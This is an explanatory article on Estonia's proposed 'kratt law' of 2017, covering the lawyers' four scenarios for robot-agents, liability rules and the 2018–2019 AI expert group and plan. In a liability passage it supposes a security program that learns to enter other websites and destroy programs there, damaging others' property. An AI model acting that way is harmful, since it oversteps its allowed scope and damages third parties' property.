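# The origins of Estonia's Kratt AI initiative: the "kratt law" proposal and the 2018 expert group

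## How did a self-driving car project lead to the call for a "kratt law"?

The "kratt law" (*kratiseadus* in Estonian) was a proposed single, general law on the legal position of algorithms and robots and on who pays for damage they cause. It came out of work on self-driving vehicles that the Estonian government began in 2016. Officials put the idea to the public in the autumn of 2017, and in March 2018 the government announced an expert group to draft the bill. In its May 2019 report, the group advised against such a law and proposed a national plan for using artificial intelligence.

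Estonia already ran much of its public life online. Its mandatory identity card carries a digital identity that people use to log in to services and sign documents. The X-Road data exchange system links the databases of state bodies and companies. By 2018, according to *AI and the Kratt momentum*, an article from the state investment agency Invest in Estonia, marriage, divorce and property sales were among the few things people still had to leave the house to do.

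The Government Office supports the prime minister and the cabinet, and its strategy unit works on questions that involve several ministries. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications was responsible for both transport and the state's information systems, and self-driving cars concerned both areas.

Marten Kaevats, the national digital adviser, worked in the strategy unit. He had trained as an architect and city planner, and PINC's conference profile *Marten Kaevats* dates his work on preparing society for self-driving transport to 2015. Siim Sikkut was the ministry's deputy secretary general for communications and state information systems, the senior civil servant for government IT. Kaevats publicly argued for the law. Sikkut spoke more about what AI could do for public services and investment, and he later chaired the expert group.

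### The kratt and its names

In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant built from hay or old household items. In the version on Eesti Elu, an Estonian-Canadian site, the builder goes to a crossroads on a Thursday night under a full moon, whistles three times, and gives the Devil his soul and three drops of blood. The kratt then comes to life and does its master's bidding, such as threshing grain or stealing. To get rid of it, the master has to set it an impossible task so that it blows up in frustration. If that fails, the kratt may turn on him, his home and his possessions.

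Sikkut gave the official reason for the word "kratt" in his foreword to the report of Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019). A third of Estonians believed that AI could bring the country many benefits, and 67% expected the government to be rather careful with it. A kratt suited both views because it is a powerful helper that does harm if its master leaves it unattended. *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, a comparative study of public law, explains the word similarly, as a creature that helped people but needed watching. Officials had used the word since 2017, two years before Sikkut's foreword, so his survey figures support the choice of name but don't show where it came from. The word stayed in use, and lawyers adopted it too, including Pilving and Mikiver (2020) in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body*, an article on algorithms that make official decisions.

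The people who started the project used "kratt" for any fully automatic information system, including "strong" AI that could solve any task as a human would. A law for kratts in this sense would have had to cover strong AI too. By May 2019, Estonia's AI Taskforce had narrowed the term to practical applications that perform a specific function, reasoning that strong AI did not yet exist.

Several labels grew from the word, and they refer to different things:

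- *Kratt law*, with the hashtag #krattlaw, was the legislative proposal of 2017 and 2018. The English text of the taskforce's report has "kratt act".
- *Kratt plan* was the name in 2019 for the national AI plan, which dealt mostly with funding, skills, data and pilot projects.
- *#bürokratt*, a pun on the Estonian word for a bureaucrat, appears in the same 2019 report as the name for a scheme to make the state's AI applications work together and to give each citizen a virtual assistant.
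- *#KrattAI* was the name of that scheme in a vision paper of 2020.

The label #KrattAI came after the events of 2017 and 2018 and never referred to the legal proposal. OECD's *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the #KrattAI vision paper to 24 February 2020, and the news site Verdict reported on it within the week. Estonia's chief information, data and technology officers wrote the paper, according to *Estonia Is Developing a Voice Assistant for Government Services* (2020). The government's description, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Extract from Artificial Intelligence for Estonia*, is of a network of public and private AI applications that people would reach by voice from any device, and it does not mention liability.

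### From road tests to a law on robots

The Government Office set up its expert group on self-driving vehicles in autumn 2016, led by Pirko Konsa. The first result came within months. According to the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Estonia Allowing a Number of Self-Driving Cars on the Streets Starting Today* (2017), companies could test self-driving cars on any public road from 2 March 2017, under the Road Administration's supervision. The permission covered levels 2 and 3 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineers' association. A driver, either in the car or at a remote control, had to be ready to take over and remained responsible for the vehicle.

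That condition meant a human was always responsible for the car, so the government could avoid the difficult question of who is responsible when there is no human driver. At level 4 the car drives itself under set conditions, and at level 5 under all conditions, so there may be nobody to take over. Konsa's group therefore kept working on responsibility, insurance, privacy and ethics.

There was political support for going further. In March 2017 two members of parliament, Rõivas, a recent prime minister, and Palling, wrote a letter inviting developers of autonomous vehicles to Estonia and promising fewer regulatory restrictions on innovation (Rõivas and Palling, 2017). At the end of July two driverless buses began a month-long run in central Tallinn as part of Estonia's presidency of the Council of the European Union. O-mag's *Self-driving bus line opened in Tallinn* quotes Kaevats as saying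 at the launch that a future in which today's newborns never need a driving licence no longer seemed far-fetched.

Parliament, meanwhile, was still regulating one type of machine at a time. Riigikogu's *Liiklusseaduse muutmise seadus* (2017), an amendment that took effect on 14 July, extended the Traffic Act to the small delivery robots that had appeared on Estonian pavements. It added a new word, *robotliikur*, to several definitions and described the robot as a device that learns about its surroundings through sensors, cameras or other equipment. Lawyers who were then studying the next generation of vehicles for the Government Office thought this detail unnecessary, because legislators cannot foresee what equipment future robots will use.

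Those lawyers wrote the 2017 analysis that the kratt law comes from. The Government Office had commissioned a report on introducing level 4 and 5 self-driving vehicles, with the ministry's transport development department as partner. Roland Pihlakas, who was working on a project about legal accountability in AI, later published passages from it, lightly reworded in places, in *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist* (Pihlakas, 2018). They show that the brief widened after feedback, and the lawyers gave most of their attention to amending general laws and to rules for robots in general. The lawyers set out four scenarios, ranging from limited legal capacity for registered robots to changes for motor vehicles alone, and only the last stayed within the original subject.

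The public heard of the idea at about the same time. A post on the blog of e-Residency, the state programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity, was titled "Estonia considers a 'kratt law' to legalise Artifical Intelligence (AI)". The post dates from around September 2017, which fits Invest in Estonia's description of the debate as a year old shortly before a summit in October 2018. The word "legalise" was inaccurate, since Estonian law did not forbid AI. Kaevats found that the law lacked a rule on who is responsible for it.

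The analysis, dated 15 October 2017, offered alternatives for discussion and concluded that robots did not need status as persons, then or in the foreseeable future. In Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*, Kaevats wrongly called it the first full draft of the law, and the reporter added, also wrongly, that it would give "human" liabilities to all bots. Sikkut was already trying to calm things down. IBTimes UK's *Estonia working on legislation to give robots and AI legal status* reports his complaint to Bloomberg about "myths and stereotypes", such as the belief that robots were taking over everything.

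### Kaevats's argument for a general law

Kaevats started with self-driving vehicles, which he told Emerging Europe are "just robots on wheels" that existing traffic rules do not adequately cover. Traffic law assumes a driver, and the 2017 legal analysis criticized it for holding the person at the wheel responsible for the driving even when the car had been in full control. But if the car is a robot, it raises the same legal problem as other machines that act without a human command. Emerging Europe reported that the kratt law would also cover refrigerators, smart teddy bears and broker bots.

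When the Estonian Government Office's *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (2018) announced the new expert group, Kaevats explained that a learning algorithm is a "black box" and that even its creator is not always sure why it made a certain decision. A programmer can trace an outcome in older software back to an instruction, but with a learning system, he argued, developers can only keep improving it until it decides as well as a human or better. In an example from the 2017 analysis, a car approaches a junction, detects another vehicle, and does not stop, because it has concluded from earlier experience, not from a programmed instruction, that it has right of way.

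This led Kaevats to ask who, among many candidates, is responsible for the results. A company may own the car and rent it out by the hour, a manufacturer sold it, several programmers may have contributed open-source code, and the system has kept learning since they all handed it over.

The last step was to prefer a single general law. If the difficulty lies in autonomous decisions rather than in cars, a rule for cars solves only part of it, and parliament will face the same debate over the next device. The lawyers gave much the same reason when they proposed a robotics law, which was meant to spare the state from writing new rules for every new technology. Kaevats expected smaller amendments to existing acts as well.

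### How much of this did existing law already cover?

A human being or a company has *legal personality*, which means it can hold rights and duties in its own name. Lawyers distinguish *passive legal capacity*, the ability to hold rights and duties, from *active legal capacity*, the ability to make valid transactions by one's own acts. Every person has passive capacity equally and without limit under Estonia's civil code, while active capacity varies from person to person. A small child, for example, can own a flat but cannot sell it. A thing has neither capacity, so when a program orders goods, the law must treat the order as the act of some person behind it. Kaevats wanted to give such orders a clear legal basis by letting an AI buy and sell on its owner's behalf, with the duties that follow.

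Liability for damage is a separate issue. An injured person ordinarily has to show that somebody was at fault. *Strict liability* removes that requirement for sources of greater danger, such as motor vehicles, so the keeper of a car has to pay for the harm it causes even if they did nothing wrong.

The 2017 analysis makes much of the case against a new law. It accepts that a new technology does not by itself make existing legislation ineffective. In several fields, courts can reach correct and fair results by interpreting technology-neutral rules, and the analysis holds that the state should regulate as little as possible and as much as necessary. It argues that existing strict liability covers accidents caused by a self-driving car, because the keeper uses the car for his own ends and bears the risks of operating it, including the risk that its automation fails. Some Estonian legal writers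 suggested exempting such cars, fearing that buyers would refuse to answer for a machine they could not control. The analysis rejects this suggestion because compulsory motor insurance already spreads the cost.

This weakens Kaevats's argument in the case it started from, the self-driving car. Strict liability applies even if nobody knows why the car failed to stop, so opaque software leaves the victim no worse off. Opacity is a problem for a person who sues the manufacturer, because they have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The analysis reports the criticism that consumers can hardly do this with complex software. Compulsory insurance also doesn't cover the vehicle keeper's own losses. Existing law fits programs without a body even less well, because it defines a thing as a physical object, and the rules on things are awkward to extend to a chatbot or a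 trading algorithm.

So the case for new rules was stronger for contracts and pure software than for traffic, although cars had prompted the discussion. The lawyers' main reason for putting those rules in a single act was clarity, and they pointed to South Korea, which had passed an act on intelligent robots in 2008 to promote the industry. Their argument was more about investment and legal certainty than about victims without a remedy, and it matched what Rõivas and Palling had promised the car industry.

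Officials kept to the general approach for another year. Konsa's group ended its work with a report on vehicles, the Estonian Government Office's *Isejuhtivate sõidukite ajastu algus* ("The beginning of the age of self-driving vehicles"). The group announced in March 2018 had the wider task of preparing a bill to allow fully autonomous information systems in all areas of life. In the autumn of 2018, Invest in Estonia reported that opinion leaned towards general algorithmic liability rather than rules for each sector. By then, the expected date for a bill had moved from March 2019, as given in the first press reports, to June.

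## What legal status would algorithms have been given?

The boldest of the four scenarios in the 2017 analysis would have made a registered robot the agent of its keeper, the person who owns or controls it. The robot could then have entered into some contracts for the keeper without becoming a legal person.

The lawyers probably worked for the firm Triniti. Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person* (2017) says Triniti prepared a legal analysis on the subject for the economy ministry. Turk, who was a partner at Triniti, defined a vehicle's "operator" in nearly the same words as the analysis in *Isejuhtivad sõidukid & kindlustus* (2019), a talk on self-driving vehicles and insurance.

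### Which machines the analysis covered

The passages that Pihlakas published define an *intelligent robot* as a device or technology that can work entirely without human control, determining its own actions and assessing their consequences according to information from its surroundings. "Technology" here means a method, so the definition includes software. It would presumably exclude a thermostat, which reacts to its surroundings but doesn't assess consequences.

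The lawyers also expected an intelligent robot to become autonomous through sensors or data exchange, to be able to learn and communicate, to adapt its behaviour, and to have some physical support. A server was enough physical support for a trading program, and a microphone and speaker were enough for Apple's Siri. A surgical robot did not count as autonomous, because a human takes part in its decisions. By the same reasoning, a shopping program that asks its owner to confirm every purchase would hardly qualify.

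### The four scenarios

1. An intelligent robot becomes a *robot-agent* once its owner enters it in a register. It then has limited passive legal capacity, limited active legal capacity, or both. The law equates it neither with a thing nor with a person, and applies the rules on either as the need arises. An unregistered robot remains a thing.
2. The robot is a thing, and the rules on things apply to it unless a statute provides otherwise, as they do to animals. Its owner or keeper can validly consent to a transaction through it.
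3. A separate robotics act defines the intelligent robot and sets out the rights, duties and liability of its producer and its keeper. The robot has no legal capacity, and nobody can declare their will through it.
4. Parliament adapts Estonian law for motor vehicles only.

The comparison with animals in scenario 2 came from legal writing abroad. It was used there to argue that a robot's keeper should be liable without proof of fault, as an animal's keeper is, when no other strict liability rule applies. It was also used to argue that the state could forbid the mistreatment of robots to protect human morals. The lawyers repeated a warning against taking the comparison too far, since machines have no sensations, instincts or will of the kind animals have. The comparison also works only if the robot always has hardware, because a thing in law is a physical object.

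The comparison with animals doesn't help with contracts either, because people don't make contracts through animals. The lawyers wanted parliament to rethink the *declaration of intention*, the act by which a person shows that they want to be bound, so that an owner's consent to a transaction made through a robot would be valid under both the general part of the civil code and the law of obligations.

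The scenarios overlapped in the lawyers' proposals. Only a registered robot could be a robot-agent, but a robot would still legally be a thing when somebody bought, rented or stored it.

### Limits on a robot-agent's authority

If a machine can conclude contracts for its keeper, the keeper needs a way to cap them and the other side needs a way to see the cap. The lawyers took their solution from the rules on people with limited active capacity, such as children and some adults under guardianship. They described three methods:

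- *Listed transactions.* A court can appoint a guardian for an adult who cannot manage certain affairs alone. By analogy, the keeper is the robot's guardian for everything except the contracts that the robot has the right to conclude in the keeper's name and interest.
- *Consent.* The robot counts as having limited capacity in every situation, and its transaction is valid if the keeper agreed beforehand. Without that agreement the transaction is void, unless the keeper approves it later. Others can also validly perform their obligations to the robot, for example by delivering goods to it.
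- *Pocket money.* The keeper sets aside a sum, and the robot may use it for any transaction the sum allows, much as a parent gives a child money to spend freely.

Guardianship rules protect people with limited capacity from bad bargains. Applied to a robot, which has nothing to lose, they would instead protect its keeper and the people who deal with it. The lawyers said they wanted to avoid transactions of uncertain validity, which would make trade unreliable.

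Under all three methods, a register of robot-agents, accessible in real time, would show the list of permitted transactions, the extent of the consent or the limit on the sum. Real-time access matters because a keeper might lower the limit a minute before the robot places an order. The lawyers also favoured a national robotics office to advise officials and companies. The state returned to part of this problem in June 2026, when it decided to design digital identities for agents that act on somebody's behalf, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*.

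### An invented example: a limit of 50 euros

Suppose Mari owns a shopping agent and has registered a pocket-money limit of 50 euros for it. The agent orders a coffee machine for 80 euros. Parts of the answer are inferences from the lawyers' proposals.

Under scenario 1, the order exceeds the agent's capacity and is void unless Mari approves it. If she approves it, she owes the shop 80 euros; otherwise she owes nothing, not even the first 50 euros, because the order is a single transaction. The shop, which could have looked up the limit before it sent the machine, has no claim against the agent either, since the agent was acting in Mari's name.

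If Mari had instead registered a list that allowed household goods without naming a sum, the order would bind her. Under the 50-euro limit, two orders of 30 euros would each be small enough, but together they would exceed the money she set aside, so the second shop would need to see how much is left as well as the original limit.

Under scenario 2, the agent has no legal capacity of its own. Mari is the buyer and the agent only conveys her consent, so the outcome depends on what she consented to. Her consent to spend up to 50 euros does not cover 80. The lawyers proposed to make consent given through a robot valid, but the published passages contain no rule for a robot that exceeds that consent. A court would probably ask what the shop could reasonably understand. The shop would have a weak case if it could read the limit in a public register. If the limit existed only in the agent's settings,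 the order would look like Mari's own, and she would be more likely to have to pay.

Scenarios 3 and 4 would leave the case to existing contract law. In none of the four does the agent itself owe the money.

### Who pays for damage?

The lawyers proposed no liability for the robot itself. Tort law, which covers compensation for harm outside a contract, requires that a wrongdoer be able to understand that an act is unlawful. Criminal law requires that an offender be able to know society's norms and act on them. The lawyers saw no reason to ascribe either ability to a robot in the foreseeable future, because the law would recognise its behaviour only in the interest of its keeper or owner. Estonian criminal law punishes companies, which are also legal abstractions, but the lawyers reported the view that punishing a machine without self-awareness makes no sense.

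The people behind a robot could still be held responsible if they used it to commit a crime, as they might use a dog or a child, or if they accepted a foreseeable result, for instance by refusing software updates. Cases in which the robot had learned the harmful behaviour were harder. The lawyers gave the example of a security program that learns to enter a website it classes as dangerous and destroy suspicious programs there, damaging other people's property. They wanted someone to answer for such an act, but noted that a keeper cannot foresee everything a robot does.

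The victim would seek compensation from the keeper, the producer or an insurer. Liivak and Lahe (2018) worked through these claims under Estonian law in *Delictual Liability for Damage Caused by Fully Autonomous Vehicles*. A claim based on fault would usually fail because an owner is not negligent when the software has a bug, although skipping updates might count as negligence. In most cases, the victim could rely instead on strict liability, which falls on the person who decides when and where the car moves, bears its costs and benefits from it.

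One exception to strict liability could leave a victim without a claim against the keeper. If an owner gives an acquaintance a free lift in a self-driving car and the acquaintance is hurt, strict liability does not apply, and the owner is probably not at fault. The acquaintance can then sue only the manufacturer.

A victim who sues the manufacturer still has to prove the defect. The 2017 analysis discussed putting data recorders in cars, but it was unclear who would own the recordings and when a manufacturer would have to hand them over. Critics also objected that such data could infringe privacy and the right not to incriminate oneself. Even if the victim proves a defect, the manufacturer escapes liability by showing that the science and technology of the time could not have detected it. Liivak and Lahe warned that if courts applied this defence too widely, product liability would lose much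 of its meaning for new technologies. Estonian case law offered little guidance, because the Supreme Court had not yet decided a product liability case.

Liability must still be established where there is insurance, because a motor insurer pays a victim only if the insured person is liable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, Luik and Kinkar (2025) warned that motor insurance might not cover some fully autonomous vehicles because no driver would be liable. They wanted to extend the existing compulsory insurance to the new risks rather than create a parallel scheme. They also described the European Commission's 2022 proposals, which would have let victims ask courts for access to evidence and rely on presumptions about causation. A reform of the product liability directive extended producers' liability to AI systems.

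Liivak and Lahe concluded that Estonia had no urgent need to amend its tort law for self-driving vehicles. Their conclusion does not extend to pure software. Product liability covers death, injury and some damage to property, so it would not cover the money a trading program loses for its owner. Registering the program as an agent would not fill that gap, because the register would show which contracts the program may conclude but not who compensates for losses from a bad one.

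Registration might even have made it less clear whether a robot's keeper was liable. In scenario 1, the lawyers expressly made the keeper of an *unregistered* robot strictly liable where the robot is a source of greater danger. For a registered robot, the rules on things or persons would apply "as needed". The keeper would presumably still have to pay, since the robot could not, but a bill would have needed to make that clear.

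### What the public heard

Press coverage began before the analysis was public. Sikkut spoke to Bloomberg on 6 October 2017, nine days before the date on the document. The resulting article, published on 10 October, fairly summarised scenario 1, describing the robot-agent as "one proposal under consideration", with a status somewhere between a separate legal personality and somebody's property.

The same article reported that Sikkut saw advantages in raising AI to the same legal level as human beings and companies. The lawyers had recommended nothing like this, so journalists who misread them were not the only source of the confusion. Sikkut added that the ministry still had to gather political support, and he hoped for new rules "within a couple of years".

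Later versions of the Bloomberg story made the proposal sound more definite. IBTimes UK wrote under its headline that the country "wants to create" the new status, and omitted that the robot-agent was one proposal among several. *Estonia plans to give robots legal recognition* (Ummelas, 2017) kept nearly all of the Bloomberg text, but its headline described an option as a plan.

Kaevats told Emerging Europe that the government intended to give "representative rights to every AI". This was close to the lawyers' idea that a robot-agent would act for its keeper and make contracts that bound the keeper. He was wrong to say "every AI", because only an intelligent robot that its owner had registered could become a robot-agent, and only if parliament chose a scenario that included agency.

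Kaevats's other phrase, the "first full draft of the law", is also an overstatement. The passages in Pihlakas contain definitions of "intelligent robot" and "operator" that parliament could have copied into an act, but they leave parliament to word the central rule on declarations of intention. Pihlakas selected passages on accountability, so the full document may contain more draft wording, but it offers four competing alternatives rather than one draft law. Australasian Lawyer's *A law firm has composed a draft law for Russia* describes a more developed text, which provided that robot agents could represent their owners, that the owner and possessor would answer for the robots' actions, and that a state register would list the robots. Maarja Rannama, a project manager at an industry group, was more accurate than Kaevats when she told Emerging Europe that the Estonian lawyers' work was a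 basis for pursuing legislation.

A year later, Invest in Estonia wrote of a separate legal status for algorithms "similar to companies". The two are somewhat alike, since a public register shows who may sign for a company and could have shown what a robot-agent was allowed to buy. But a company owns its assets and owes its own debts. The lawyers had expressly excluded the creation of a new kind of person from their analysis, and pointed out that even companies can act only through human beings.

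### Electronic persons and the humanist objection

The idea of treating robots as legal persons came from the wider European debate. In 2014, guidelines from RoboLAW, an EU project on regulating robotics, suggested that robots might in limited cases receive a status like a company's so that they could be parties to contracts. In 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that a draft motion in the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" with their own rights and obligations, including an obligation to compensate for damage they caused. The German engineering association VDMA objected that the proposals were too complicated and too early. The Parliament's resolution of February 2017 urged the Commission to consider legislation and a possible special status for robots.

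The draft motion also included a register, which would have linked each robot to a fund that covered its liabilities and could pay victims. The Estonian register would instead have shown how far a robot could bind its keeper.

Triniti told Bloomberg that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities "goes against Europe's humanist history of law". Emerging Europe added the word "detrimentally" to the quotation and presented it as a hurdle for the Estonian plan. If Triniti wrote the analysis, the firm was objecting to personhood and not to the kratt law, since its own proposals included a robotics act. Triniti's later *Autonomous Auto in Latvia* supports this reading, because it recommended further study of a general robotics law there.

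Consistent with the objection, the analysis gives the reason that a robot's purpose, however intelligent it is, is to carry out a task set by its producer or keeper, so in law it can only represent somebody. In line with this reasoning, under the agency model the contracts belong to the keeper, the robot has no interests of its own to defend in court, and no human can escape liability by blaming it.

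The model answers the objection less well if a robot-agent also receives *passive* capacity, meaning rights and duties of its own, as scenario 1 allowed. *The Risks and Challenges of Legal Person- or Agenthood of Artificial Intelligence* (Pihl, 2020), a law thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, uses an old definition under which anything given rights or duties is a legal person. According to the 2017 analysis, legal writers call a robot with passive capacity an "electronic person" as well as an "agent". A limited form of passive capacity would also be new to Estonian law. The lawyers' aim did not require it, because a robot needs only limited active capacity to order goods in its keeper's name.

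## Who was in the 2018 expert group, and what did it propose?

The expert group had 17 members, most of them from the state, the universities and the IT industry. Its initial mandate was to write a law, but its proposals dealt mostly with pilot projects, grants and training.

The Estonian Government Office and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications announced the group on 27 March 2018. The members had to prepare a bill that would allow fully autonomous information systems in all areas of life, make the law clear and provide for supervision. They also had to write a national AI strategy describing the kinds of kratt most useful to the state and to companies. The two founding bodies also planned a test environment, since Sikkut believed developers were looking for one and would bring investment. The deadline was April 2019.

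In its May 2019 report, the group, which called itself Estonia's AI Taskforce in English, listed informing the public as a third task. To do this, it had set up the website kratid.ee, where it collected ideas for new kratts and presented existing ones.

### Starting date and leadership

The documents give different dates for the group's start. One chapter of the taskforce's report puts it at the beginning of 2018, and another puts it in the middle of the year. Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe (2019), in *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?"), give March 2018. All three worked on the legal analysis, but their source for the date is the project's announcement, which referred to a group still "to be created". The Ministry of Justice (Justiitsministeerium), which had a seat in the group, gives August 2018 in a footnote to its *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise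 kavatsus* (2020), a paper preparing later legislation. Most likely, the government announced the project in March and convened the members in August, which left them about nine months.

According to the announcement, the Government Office was coordinating the work, but according to the report, the ministry led it alongside the Government Office. Sikkut chaired the group, and Kaevats was an ordinary member. The Government Office still did much of the administration. Its strategy unit put the legal analysis out to tender, and the Estonian original of the report, *Eesti tehisintellekti kasutuselevõtu eksperdirühma aruanne*, was published under the office's Estonian name, Riigikantselei.

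### The members

Nine of the 17 members came from public bodies. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications had three seats. The Government Office, the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Education and Research, the Information System Authority, Statistics Estonia and the business support agency Enterprise Estonia had one each.

The University of Tartu, Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) and Tallinn University each sent a professor. The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications had a seat, and its alternate member was Maarja Rannama, who had commented on the 2017 analysis in the press. Two members came from the companies Veriff, which verifies people's identity online, and MindTitan, which builds and advises on AI systems. The consultancy EY held the last two seats, supported the group's work and wrote up the report.

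The legal working group was a separate, larger body. Reet Pärgmäe of TalTech led it, and 14 of its members came from the university. The attorney Jaanus Tehver of the law firm Tehver & Partnerid was also a member. Ten ministries and the Tax and Customs Board sent officials. The few members from business included people from the telecoms company Telia and from MindTitan, and Roland Pihlakas, who had published the passages from the 2017 analysis.

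Neither membership list includes a consumer organisation, a trade union, a civil liberties group, an insurer or the data protection authority. The member closest to an independent representative of the public was Mart Susi, a professor of human rights law at Tallinn University. This gap matters because liability rules decide how a loss is divided among the maker of a system, its user and the person it harms. Developers and users of AI had representatives in the group, but possible victims relied on officials and academics to consider their interests.

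The membership later became narrower. About three years after the start, estonia.ee's *Data as an Enabler* listed the current task force as six officials and two representatives of the IT association, with no academics.

### How the group worked

The group and EY interviewed companies that developed or used AI, officials from three ministries, IT specialists at two universities, and the agencies that award business and research grants. Working groups on law, education and the public sector discussed the results. The group also studied other countries' AI strategies and concluded that few emphasized the public sector much. Estonia, which already had a digital state, could stand out in that area if it moved quickly.

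Officials had been discussing the question in public since 2017, but the legal work started late. According to Kerikmäe and colleagues, the Government Office held the tender in October 2018, and TalTech and Tehver's firm worked for about five months, from December to April. The lawyers first looked for problems in existing legislation, then assessed impacts and future scenarios, and finally worked on the groundwork for a possible bill.

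They shared their early ideas at a conference on kratts in Tallinn on 30 January 2019, less than two months after they began. In *Autonoomsete intelligentsete tehnoloogiate kasutamisega seotud õiguslikud küsimused*, Kerikmäe and Tehver (2019) presented the legal questions that autonomous intelligent technologies raise. The taskforce used proposals from the conference in its report.

### How the meaning of "kratt" narrowed

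The announcement had presented the kratt as fully autonomous, but the report described it as an application of *narrow* AI, built for one specific task, such as a customer service chatbot that answers the simpler questions. Kratts could be pure software or part of a machine such as a drone or a driverless vehicle. Unlike ordinary programs, they reached a solution through machine learning instead of following instructions fixed in advance.

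The taskforce found that the AI systems in Estonia's public sector helped officials decide but took no decisions independently. The state therefore had no kratts under the announcement's definition, and the bill would have dealt with machines that its own agencies did not yet use. The new definition gave the group 16 existing kratts to work on, all with practical problems of money, staff and data. The narrower meaning also made it easier to treat a kratt as a tool that people use, which was the lawyers' starting point when they advised against a single kratt law.

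The taskforce reported that one institution had delayed a project because its staff could not agree on what "kratt" and "machine learning" meant.

The new definition of a kratt also excluded programs with fixed rules, which do not learn but can decide a person's case without any human involvement. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), a survey of automated decisions in Europe, a council member of the Unemployment Insurance Fund said that 50% of the fund's benefit decisions were fully automated. Whether the software learns makes little difference to an applicant it wrongly refuses. The Ministry of Justice (Justiitsministeerium) recognised this in 2020 and used the wider term "algorithmic systems", which covers both kinds of software.

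### Pilot projects first

The group wanted agencies to start pilot projects at once, in as many fields as possible, and the government to begin work on a long-term strategy in 2021. Other countries had started with a long-term vision. The Estonian group thought officials needed some experience of what AI could do, and where it failed, before they could write a serious strategy. It decided against naming a few priority fields because that might hold back useful projects in others.

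The 16 public-sector systems of May 2019 included software that detected whether farmers had mown their meadows, as a check on subsidies. Others predicted where the police should send highway patrols and counted vehicles in Tallinn from camera images. Some of the 16 were still in testing, although Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI* reported all of them as implemented. The group's target was 50 systems by the end of 2020, at an estimated initial cost of 7 to 8 million euros. It also wanted to increase the number of institutions using kratts from 10 to 25 and to create five basic components, such as tools for transcription or image tagging, that any agency could reuse.

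The number of projects turned out to be a poor measure of progress. The official total rose, and estonia.ee later reported 80 projects, including private ones. But the National Audit Office (Riigikontroll) found in *Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes* (2025) that the government's list of more than 130 solutions was two to three years out of date and included some that agencies had abandoned. Specialists the auditors interviewed doubted that several other solutions on the list were AI, because those solutions could not learn. The 48 public bodies that answered the auditors' survey had fewer than 30 solutions in active use.

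The taskforce had seen some of the reasons for this in 2019. Several agencies had put projects on hold for over a year because they could not hire a specialist and did not want an outside project manager. Others avoided EU funding because they might have to repay it if a project failed. Data was often missing or of poor quality, and in health care much of it was in free-text fields. The taskforce therefore proposed funding experiments that might fail, auditing agencies' data, and appointing a chief data officer in every ministry. These officers would mediate between staff who knew what a service needed and staff who knew what the technology could do.

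### Money for companies and universities

Estonia's companies were less digital than its government. In the European Commission's 2018 index of digital economies, Estonia ranked ninth in the EU overall but twentieth for businesses' use of digital technology. A company that keeps its records on paper has little data to train an AI system on, so the group wanted to extend the state's support for digitalisation, worth up to 50 million euros, from manufacturing to sectors such as retail, transport and construction.

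The expert group proposed two grants for companies that develop AI products. A pilot project could receive up to 50,000 euros and a full product up to 200,000, with the company paying 30% of the cost of either. The budgets were 2 million euros for at least 40 pilots and 4 million for at least 20 products over two years. A product had to be profitable after two years, but a pilot did not have to make a profit. The group reasoned that nobody knows in advance how accurate a model will be, and that a chatbot that understands less than half of what customers write is not worth developing further.

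The universities trained too few specialists. The basic state grant for doctoral students was 660 euros a month, far below what they could earn in the IT sector. The group asked for eight more senior lecturers and set targets of at least 50 master's students and 20 doctoral students specialising in AI within two years.

### A virtual assistant for dealing with the state

The most ambitious proposal was *#bürokratt*, the scheme to link the state's AI applications. People do not want to know which agency handles which part of their problem, so the group proposed a single interface that would pass a user's request and data from one agency's kratt to another's. The group preferred, for example, ten linked chatbots to one large one, because the others could keep working if one broke down and each would be easier to replace.

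In the long term, everyone would have a personal assistant that carried out official business automatically, within the authority its user had given it. The assistant was close to the robot-agent of the 2017 analysis, but the taskforce treated it as a matter of system design and language technology and proposed no legal status for it. The assistant had to understand Estonian, which the group considered important for the language's survival.

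The state first built something more modest. According to Riigikontroll, by 2025 Bürokratt was a chatbot used by ten public bodies, and its development had cost more than 6 million euros.

### Why the group left out the labour market

The report does not cover the effects of AI on jobs. The taskforce explained that Estonia's main problem was a shortage of suitable workers, which kratts could relieve. The Ministry of Social Affairs and the Ministry of Education and Research were also already working on retraining.

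But a general labour shortage does not protect people whose tasks a machine takes over, because a clerk who loses a routine job cannot fill a vacancy for a data scientist without training. ERR News' *Labour market need increasing for people with specific skills* cites the Foresight Centre, the Estonian parliament's think tank, as saying that automation was already reducing the number of routine, low-skill jobs. OSKA's *Estonian labour market today and tomorrow* forecasts that total employment will stay about the same from 2019 to 2027 while routine jobs decline. This forecast supports the group's view that AI would not cause mass unemployment, but it also means that many people would have to change occupation.

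The group expected kratts to take over routine work from officials, and it accepted that Estonia would need more retraining in future. Because ministries divide responsibilities between them, the group could reasonably leave the details to others. But the Ministry of Social Affairs had no seat in the main group, so nobody there was responsible for linking plans for automation to plans for the workers affected.

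### The government's plan for 2019–2021

The e-Estonia Council, the government committee for digital policy, approved the action plan on 5 June 2019, according to Estonian World. The cabinet adopted the final text, *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (Government of Estonia, 2019), on 25 July. The government expected to invest at least 10 million euros over the three years.

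Most of this budget was existing funding. Three programmes already under way could account for about 8.3 million euros of it: a centre for machine learning and data science, three university research groups, and a research project on automated decision support in state institutions. The plan included an estimate of at least 500,000 euros for pilot projects in government agencies in 2019 and 2020, with the final sum depending on applications. The taskforce had estimated that reaching 50 kratts would cost 7 to 8 million euros.

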